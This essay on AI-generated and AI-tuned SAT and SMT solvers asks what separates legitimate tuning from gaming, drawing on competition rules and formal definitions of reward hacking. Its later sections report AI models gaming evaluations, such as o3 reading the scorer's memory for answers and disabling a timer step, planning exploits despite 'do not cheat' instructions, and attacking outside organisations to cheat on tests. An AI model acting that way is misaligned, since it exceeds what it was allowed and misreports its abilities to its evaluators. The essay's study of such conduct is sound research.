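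One of the generated restart rules stored running averages in static variables, which keep their values between calls to a function. This caused no trouble in the experiments, where each program ran one solver, but two solvers in the same program would mix up their averages. Testing on new formulas would not expose this fault as long as the harness ran only one solver per program. SATLUTION's rules banned such variables.

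### What each system held out

AutoModSAT's main results come from the same sets of formulas it wrote the solvers for. Five of these sets have only 20 formulas each, so luck in choosing among about 50 versions could account for a noticeable part of a 30% or 40% gain. Sun and colleagues also tested the solvers on other formulas. The solvers worked well on new formulas from the same domain but had difficulty in other domains, as the researchers expected.

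The table separates the evidence for AutoModSAT, SATLUTION and Green and colleagues' specialised solvers.

| System | Formulas used for tuning | New formulas from the same families | Families never used |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoModSAT | More than 30% better than Kissat and CaDiCaL on average | Gains carried over | Gains carried over poorly |
| SATLUTION | Better than the 2024 and 2025 winners | 13 more solved than the 2025 winner, on a set that may mix familiar and new families | No separate result |
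| Green and colleagues' solvers | Scores about 1% better than on held-out formulas | About five times as good as the best of four competition winners | Most solvers refuse such formulas |

Only the middle column matters to a company that regularly solves similar formulas. Competition organisers usually want a solver that also works on unfamiliar problems, so the last column, which has the least evidence, matters more to them.

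The International Planning Competition tests whether planning programs can adapt to kinds of problem that are new to them. *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, by Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues, reports on an October 2025 seminar where Malte Helmert described this approach. A kind of problem is "effectively burned" once the competition has used it, so the organisers have to invent new ones, which is among their hardest tasks.

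### New formulas in the SAT Competition

For 2026, the SAT Competition created subcategories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in every track. These solvers are subject to the same rules and limits as other solvers, so in the main track they must supply certificates for their answers. They cannot win the regular prizes, but the best AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in each track receive a separate award.

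The SAT Competition also requires each main-track team to submit 20 formulas that no previous competition has used, according to its *Benchmarks* page. At least ten must be moderately difficult, meaning that the old solver MiniSat cannot solve them within a minute but the team's own solver can solve them within an hour. The 2025 call had the same requirement, so it was not a response to AI, but it is especially useful against a search that can adapt thousands of lines of code to public formulas.

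Each team still knows its own 20 formulas, and its solver can solve at least ten of them. In 2025 only six formulas separated first place from second. A team could therefore gain a decisive advantage by adding code that works only on its own submissions, and language models have made such code easy to write. The organisers could detect this by recalculating each solver's score without its team's formulas.

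SMT-COMP relies much less on new problems. Its 2026 problems come from the previous year's release of the public library. Winterer and colleagues say this keeps participants' exposure to the problems fair. Everyone has the same access, but a team with a large automated search can make much more use of it. Scrambling does not hide which family a problem belongs to, so the competition cannot show how well a solver handles problems that its developers have never had access to.

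### The 10% rule for derived solvers

SMT-COMP has a rule for derived solvers, which extend another group's solver, but no separate category for AI. From 2026, a derived solver can win a division only if its PAR-2 score is at least 10% better than the original's. Winterer and colleagues explain that if the improvement is small, the success belongs to the original solver. The organisers still run every derived solver and publish its results, and its developers must now submit their source code.

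This standard is demanding in some cases. In the 2025 SAT Competition, which had no such rule, the winner's PAR-2 score was 6.5% better than the second-place solver's and 8.6% better than the third-place solver's.

How demanding it is depends on the division's difficulty. Suppose a division has 100 problems and the original solver takes 100 seconds on each one it solves. SMT-COMP's limit is 1,200 seconds, and each unsolved problem counts as twice that, or 2,400 seconds. A derived solver is no faster on the problems the original solves, but it solves some additional ones in 600 seconds each. Each additional problem lowers its average by 18 seconds.

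| Problems the original solves | Original's PAR-2 | Improvement needed | Additional problems needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,940 | 194 | 11 |
| 80 | 560 | 56 | 4 |
| 98 | 146 | 14.6 | 1 |

A solver can pass in an easy division by getting lucky on one problem, but may fail in a hard division despite solving ten more problems than the original. The rule also doesn't apply to a group that uses AI to improve its own solver.

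### Whether AI solvers should compete separately

One argument for separate categories is about credit. In 2026 the SAT Competition gave Armin Biere an award for open-source solvers whose code, according to the University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* page, was the basis of many winners. SATLUTION started from such code, and Yu and colleagues thank the SAT community for nearly three decades of work. If a system like this could win the main prize after a few weeks of computing, people might have less reason to write new solvers and publish their code.

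Human teams have also long built on other people's solvers. The University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* page describes that year's runners-up as descendants of earlier versions of Kissat. If the credit is unfair because of reuse, the same rule should apply to people and language models, as it does in SMT-COMP.

A competition could also divide the credit by calculation. At the seminar that Fichte and colleagues describe, Lars Kotthoff proposed using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each participant adds over all the orders in which they could join a group. Suppose solver A solves 300 formulas, and solver B, which extends A, solves the same 300 and ten more. If A comes first, it adds 300 and B adds 10. If B comes first, it adds 310 and A adds nothing. The Shapley values are therefore

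- A: (300 + 0)/2 = 150
- B: (10 + 310)/2 = 160.

This still gives B more credit than A, although B depends on A's code. Kotthoff's other version accounts for when each solver appeared. Since A came first, it receives 300 and B receives 10. This score rewards real progress by any method and gives little to a near-copy. But it needs reliable dates, and it does not replace a ranking for users who want the fastest solver.

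Separate categories also let people compete on more comparable terms. SATLUTION ran its candidates on 800 machines at once. Few academic teams could do that, and a separate prize lets the others compete without matching that computing power. The seminar's panel on benchmarks favoured special tracks over strict exclusions and expected solvers written by generative AI to become a concern soon. Competitions had faced a similar problem with portfolios, which combine several existing solvers.

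The opposing view is that tuning has always been allowed and only the result matters. A chip maker that receives a correct, checked answer in half the time has no reason to care who wrote the restart rule. It is also hard to separate AI tuning from other tuning. Researchers tuned Spear automatically in 2007, long before language models could write code, and SATLUTION needed people to guide it. The SAT Competition applies its restriction to solvers "flagged" as AI-generated or AI-tuned. If a team can avoid the restriction by leaving out the flag, the rule penalises honest teams, and inspecting the source code may not reveal whether a team used AI.

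Separate prizes can also obscure which solver is best. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, a research group that competed, lists satsuma-iter+kissat as the main-track winner, with 276 formulas solved. It does not include results for the AI subcategories, so readers cannot tell from it whether an AI-generated or AI-tuned solver did better. The total is not comparable with the 2025 winner's 327 because the formulas changed.

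The case for separate prizes is reasonable as long as the organisers publish all the scores together. AI solvers face the same formulas, limits and certificate checks as the rest, so users could then compare them directly, and the separation would affect only who receives the prizes. Treating the AI label as a sign of gaming would be a mistake, because a person can fit a solver to last year's formulas by hand, and a language model can produce one that does well on formulas nobody had used for tuning.

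## Which criteria separate intended exploitation from gaming

A language model and a person can write the same solver, so knowing who did the tuning does not settle whether a good score is legitimate. The cases so far suggest seven other criteria:

1. The designer intended people to use the solver this way.
2. The tuner stayed within the interface it had permission to use.
3. The answers pass an independent check.
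4. The measured cost is the real cost.
5. The gain persists across the scope of the claim.
6. The result is useful to a class of problems wider than the benchmark.
7. Whoever reports the result discloses how they obtained it.

Each of these criteria sometimes gives the wrong verdict, either by condemning honest tuning or by passing a misleading result.

### Intention and permission

Much good tuning uses a solver in ways its developer did not anticipate. Babić had considered removing a technique from Spear before a tuner found settings that made it useful. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare two surprises from machine learning. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, astonished experts with a move that proved pivotal in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. A robot arm was supposed to place a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended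 on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block over. Nobody had planned either solution. Krakovna and colleagues place them on a spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to tell such solutions apart. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collect 26 stories of this kind and conclude that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits.

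One useful criterion is the outcome the designer intended, rather than the method. AlphaGo won, as its designers intended, but the block task's designers did not get the stack they wanted. However, people rarely describe the outcome they want in full. The GPU kernel that stopped multiplying once it reached zero was wrong only for infinite or invalid values, which some users would not care about. The solver's developer, the harness author and the final user may also want different things.

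Permission is easier to check, because someone can write down which parameters a tuner may change. But the tuner in the Glucose case changed only parameters that the developers had exposed, and it still produced wrong answers. The US standards agency NIST gives another example in a 2025 discussion of cheating on AI evaluations. Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, found models looking up benchmark answers with internet search tools. When it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. The models had permission to search, but that did not make their scores a good measure of problem-solving.

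A tuner can also break a rule and still produce something useful. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a task that allowed only a few PyTorch operations. Models often used forbidden ones and scored very high. METR could not tell whether they had broken the rule to raise their scores or had forgotten it. A program that uses the forbidden operations fails the task as set, but it might suit a user who has no reason to avoid them.

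### Answers, costs and scope

Correct answers and accurate times are not enough on their own, since Weber's lookup solver had both.

It is also not always obvious which measure of running time should count. A solver that takes ten minutes to solve a problem with four processor cores fully busy uses 40 minutes of processor time. Under the SMT-COMP rules by Winterer and colleagues, this run succeeds in the parallel score, which allows 20 minutes of elapsed time, but fails in the sequential score, which allows 20 minutes of processor time. Both measurements are accurate, but the parallel score matters more to someone waiting for an answer, and the sequential score to someone paying for processors.

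Testing whether a gain persists catches overtuning but can miss a solver bug or a faulty clock. People can also defend a poor result by narrowing the claim. For example, "fastest on these 154,238 public problems" would be true of Weber's solver.

A rule that an optimisation must be useful for a wider class of cases excludes the compiler optimisation that fitted only SPEC's XML program. But it would also exclude a solver tuned to one hospital's rosters, which is legitimate, and it would allow the tiling of matrix300, which was widely useful but made the overall SPEC score misleading.

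Disclosure lets readers judge a claim. SPEC requires testers to describe their methods in terms that a "performance-aware user" can follow, and SMT-COMP requires one or two pages about each solver. But disclosing an exploit does not make it legitimate. METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast GPU kernel. The model's program searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the step that made the timer wait for the GPU. A comment in the code explained this. A speedup can also be real without disclosure, as when a commercial solver is faster because of heuristics its developer keeps secret.

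### Three definitions of reward hacking

Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to define this problem formally. In their field, a program learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, by maximising a numerical reward. The reward is often a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. In solver tuning, the configuration corresponds to the policy and the tuning score to the proxy. The true objective might be to solve future problems correctly in as little time as possible.

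Write P(θ) for the proxy score of configuration θ and T(θ) for its true value, with higher numbers better. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the proxy hackable if there are two configurations θ and θ′ with

P(θ) < P(θ′) and T(θ) > T(θ′).

A score is hackable if it ranks a worse result above a better one, because a tuner can then improve the score while making the real result worse. Suppose a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to its owner. A reward for cleaning the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom leaves out the kitchen but is not hackable, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one, although it sometimes ranks them equal.

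Such safe proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may include random choices of every kind, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two is constant. A solver example shows why random choices matter:

| Configuration | Seconds on tuning formulas | Seconds on new formulas |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 105 |
| Y | 80 | 100 |
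| Z | 60 | 60 |

Both columns rank Z first, Y second and X last, so the tuning score is unhackable if the tuner has to pick one of the three. Suppose the tuner can also use a mixture that runs X on a random 55% of formulas and Z on the rest. The mixture averages 82 seconds on the tuning formulas and about 85 on new ones. The tuning score therefore ranks Y above the mixture, although Y is 15 seconds slower on new formulas.

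With a finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. A solver's configurations often form a finite list, so such a proxy is possible in principle, but the theorem does not show that the average runtime on 50 formulas qualifies. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". Any reversal makes a proxy hackable, even one that a search would be very unlikely to find, so a proxy can be hackable without anyone ever exploiting it.

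Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from ordinary behaviour before any optimisation, which they call the base policy. They require the proxy to correlate with the true objective under that behaviour, which rules out scores that were never sensible targets. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse than the base policy on the true objective:

T(chosen) < T(base).

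In one experiment, a program controlled a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. It was rewarded for a high average traffic speed, which normally means shorter journeys. The program learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars behind the blockage stood still, and the true score, based on total commuting time, was about 25 times as bad as with ordinary driving.

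Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee, but it is weak when a tuner picks one extreme configuration. Suppose the base policy picks at random among k configurations whose tuning scores and true scores have a correlation of r. If the chosen configuration's tuning score is z standard deviations better than average, their theorem guarantees that it is truly better than average when

z > √((1 − r²)(k − 1)).

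With 1,000 configurations and a correlation of 0.9, z would have to exceed 13.8, which a tuner will rarely achieve. A test on held-out instances is much more informative because it measures the chosen configuration directly.

Later work, including *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), has kept the comparison with a base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

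Krakovna and colleagues informally define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They count the training environment as part of the specification, so a solver's specification also includes the choice of formulas used for tuning.

### Is overtuning a form of hacking?

Whether overtuning counts as gaming depends on which of the three definitions is used. In the earlier example of four configurations, the default took 105 seconds on new formulas. The tuner found a configuration that took 85 seconds, but replaced it with one that took 95 because the replacement was faster on the tuning formulas. The table compares this case with four others.

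| Case | Skalse and colleagues: hackable score? | Laidlaw and colleagues: hacking? | Krakovna and colleagues: gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtuned, but still faster than the default | yes | no | probably not |
| Overtuned, and slower than the default | yes | yes | yes |
| Luckiest of 1,000 equally good seeds | no | no | yes |
| Kernel that fools the clock and is no faster, when a faster honest one exists | yes | no | yes |
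| Fast wrong answers that do more harm than the time saved is worth | yes | yes | yes |

Apart from ties, overtuning always involves a reversal of the kind Skalse and colleagues describe, because some earlier leader had a worse tuning score but a better true one. A score can also be hackable without overtuning. In the same example, one configuration took 70 seconds on new formulas but never led the search. If the tuner had stopped while the 85-second configuration led, there would have been no overtuning, but the score would still have ranked that configuration above the faster 70-second one.

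If the base policy is the search's starting configuration, Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold for hacking is the same as the threshold for severe overtuning. Only about a tenth of the machine-learning searches that Schneider and colleagues analysed would then count as hacking.

The rows on seeds and clocks show a weakness of the formal definitions. Choosing the luckiest seed does no harm, since all the seeds are equally good, and a kernel that only fools the clock may run exactly as fast as the original. The true objective has not fallen in either case, but the reported speedup is false. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the same point about language models. In one case, an AI judge accepted 23.1% of a model's explanations before a change to the model's instructions and 80.0% after it. The new instructions copied vocabulary the judge favoured, and the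 model was no more precise at identifying defects.

Wahi suggests also measuring how far the gap between proxy and true reward has grown since the start. For a solver, this is

excess = reported saving − real saving.

The overtuned configuration that beats the default has a reported saving of 40 seconds and a real one of 10, so the excess is 30 seconds. For the luckiest of 1,000 seeds in the earlier calculation, the excess is about 32 seconds, all of it due to luck. This measure also covers the false clock, and wrong answers if the user can express their harm in seconds. But it doesn't identify the cause of the excess, which determines the remedy. Using more instances reduces the effect of luck, while a bug or a false clock has to be fixed. So it makes sense to keep overtuning separate from gaming, even though Skalse and colleagues' definition covers both.

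### Six hard cases

A company that will always use one tuned seed should test it on new formulas, not compare it with other seeds' results on the old ones. If runtimes have a standard deviation of 50 seconds and the company compares two seeds on 100 new formulas, the difference in their mean runtimes has a standard error of 50 × √(2/100), or about 7 seconds, assuming the runtimes are independent. A lead of 20 seconds would be good evidence of a real gain. The company could then say that its system has become faster, but not that it has found a better algorithm.

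A factory needs a schedule for a single job. Its tuner tries 39 configurations that each time out after 30 minutes, and then the 40th solves the problem in three minutes. There are no future problems, so the settings don't need to work again or help anyone else. If a checker confirms that the schedule obeys the factory's rules, the tuning has succeeded. But the whole process took 19 hours and 33 minutes, and anyone who reports a solving time of three minutes is leaving out the 39 failed runs.

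SPEC's 2017 rules treat a published result as an observation of performance, a declaration that other people can obtain it, and a claim that the methods are mature and generally applicable. In the Intel case, the compiler transformation was correct, the observation was accurate, and anyone with the same compiler could repeat the result. But the transformation was too narrow to support the claim of general applicability. An offer limited to users of the XML program it targeted would not make that claim.

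*Relaxed precision that users accept.* Suppose a compiler flag doubles a program's speed but causes errors of up to 0.5%, which suits a game developer but not an engineer who needs results within 0.1%. SPEC sets no fixed standard of accuracy because programming languages generally don't. It expects accuracy appropriate to a wider class of applications than its benchmarks, and encourages compiler makers to document any limits so that users get "no surprises". The claim "twice as fast, with errors of up to 0.5%" is fair to both users if the slower version was allowed the same errors. Leaving out the errors would mislead the engineer, even if the game developer accepts them.

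Nobody meant to exploit the bug in the Glucose case, but it was still gaming, because false answers raised the score. If the researchers had learned about the bug and published their record anyway, the configuration and score would have been the same, but they would also have been cheating, because they would have been deceiving their readers.

Some SMT-COMP problems have no established answer. Winterer and colleagues remove such a problem if two solvers that made no errors on the problems with known answers disagree about it. Otherwise, they count any "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" answer to it as correct. If every solver has the same bug, they will all get credit for the same wrong answer.

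Adding more solvers does not help if they all share the same fault. Five solvers that each make independent errors on 1% of problems will all be wrong together about once in 10 billion problems. If they also share a fault that affects one problem in 1,000, they will all be wrong at least that often. A result that depends on the shared fault is false, even though nobody can show it yet. It would be unreasonable to accuse its authors of anything, but they can make the result easier to correct by naming the checkers it has passed.

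### Conduct or claim

These cases leave two competing views of gaming. One is that gaming is wrongful conduct by the tuner, such as breaking a rule or knowingly using a method that the user would reject. The other is that gaming occurs when the score doesn't support the claim that someone bases on it.

The conduct view fits the ordinary idea of cheating. A competitor that secretly stores answers to the competition's problems has cheated, even if its solver is the best and would have won anyway. Rules about conduct are also easier to apply in advance. SMT-COMP can forbid solvers from recognising its problems without first measuring how much recognition would distort the results.

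Conduct matters more when the tuner is a language model that can describe what its user wants. After o3 had planned one of its exploits, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR also tested different instructions for one of its tasks, with 20 runs for each version, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results. The model planned to exploit the scoring in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% when the instructions asked for methods the designer had probably intended. With so few runs, the increase to 95% may be chance, but the requests clearly did not stop the model from planning exploits.

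How a model comes to use an exploit can also affect what it does later. Rogero describes Anthropic research in which models that learned to exploit their training tasks became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the models during training that such exploits were acceptable reduced this effect, although researchers don't fully understand why and the method has gaps. The exploit and the score can be identical with and without that permission, so someone who judges only the claim would miss the difference.

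The claim view has even more trouble when someone discards the score. Rogero reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face and several other organisations, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. Discarding the test results would prevent any false claim about the models' abilities, but the attacks would be just as serious.

The conduct view is of little use for judging a blind search. ParamILS and SMAC have no model of what their users want, so they cannot be shown to have exploited a bug on purpose. Under this view, the faulty Glucose configuration would not count as gaming, even though it gave wrong answers.

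Even with language models, conduct can be hard to judge. On some tasks, o3 consistently described its exploits as what the user wanted. On another METR task, models often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking because the models might have learned the habit from successful exploits in training, but it acknowledged that the label was debatable. The attempt could not have raised the score, so it did not distort the measurement.

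NIST takes the claim view when judging whether an evaluation is valid. It argues that validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model understood that it did, because a score obtained through a loophole may not predict how the model will perform elsewhere. NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of instructions as a separate and important issue. It also points out that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that follow the instructions.

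Taken alone, the claim view is too broad, because it would count every overstated result as gaming, including those caused by honest overtuning or by a machine that slowed down during the baseline run. It still needs the condition that the score rose through something its designers did not mean to reward. This condition brings back some judgement about intention, but the designers' intention is usually easier to establish than what a tuner understood.

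The view can also be too lenient, because people choose what to claim. Weber presented his lookup solver as a demonstration of a weakness in the competition, so he misled nobody. If someone had entered the same program as a real solver, its score would have implied an ability it did not have. The claim view can tell these two cases apart if it counts what a score implies in its setting as well as what its author writes. Otherwise, a competitor could avoid every objection with a narrow disclaimer that few people read.

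For solver tuning, the claim view, with these two corrections, is the better test of whether to believe a speedup. It applies equally to a person, a blind search and a language model. Independent checkers, clocks and held-out instances can provide the evidence. A tuner's conduct is better evidence of what the tuner may do next, and it matters in its own right when someone breaks competition rules or harms other people. METR separates the two questions by trying to remove successful exploits from the capability scores it reports and publishing how often it finds them.
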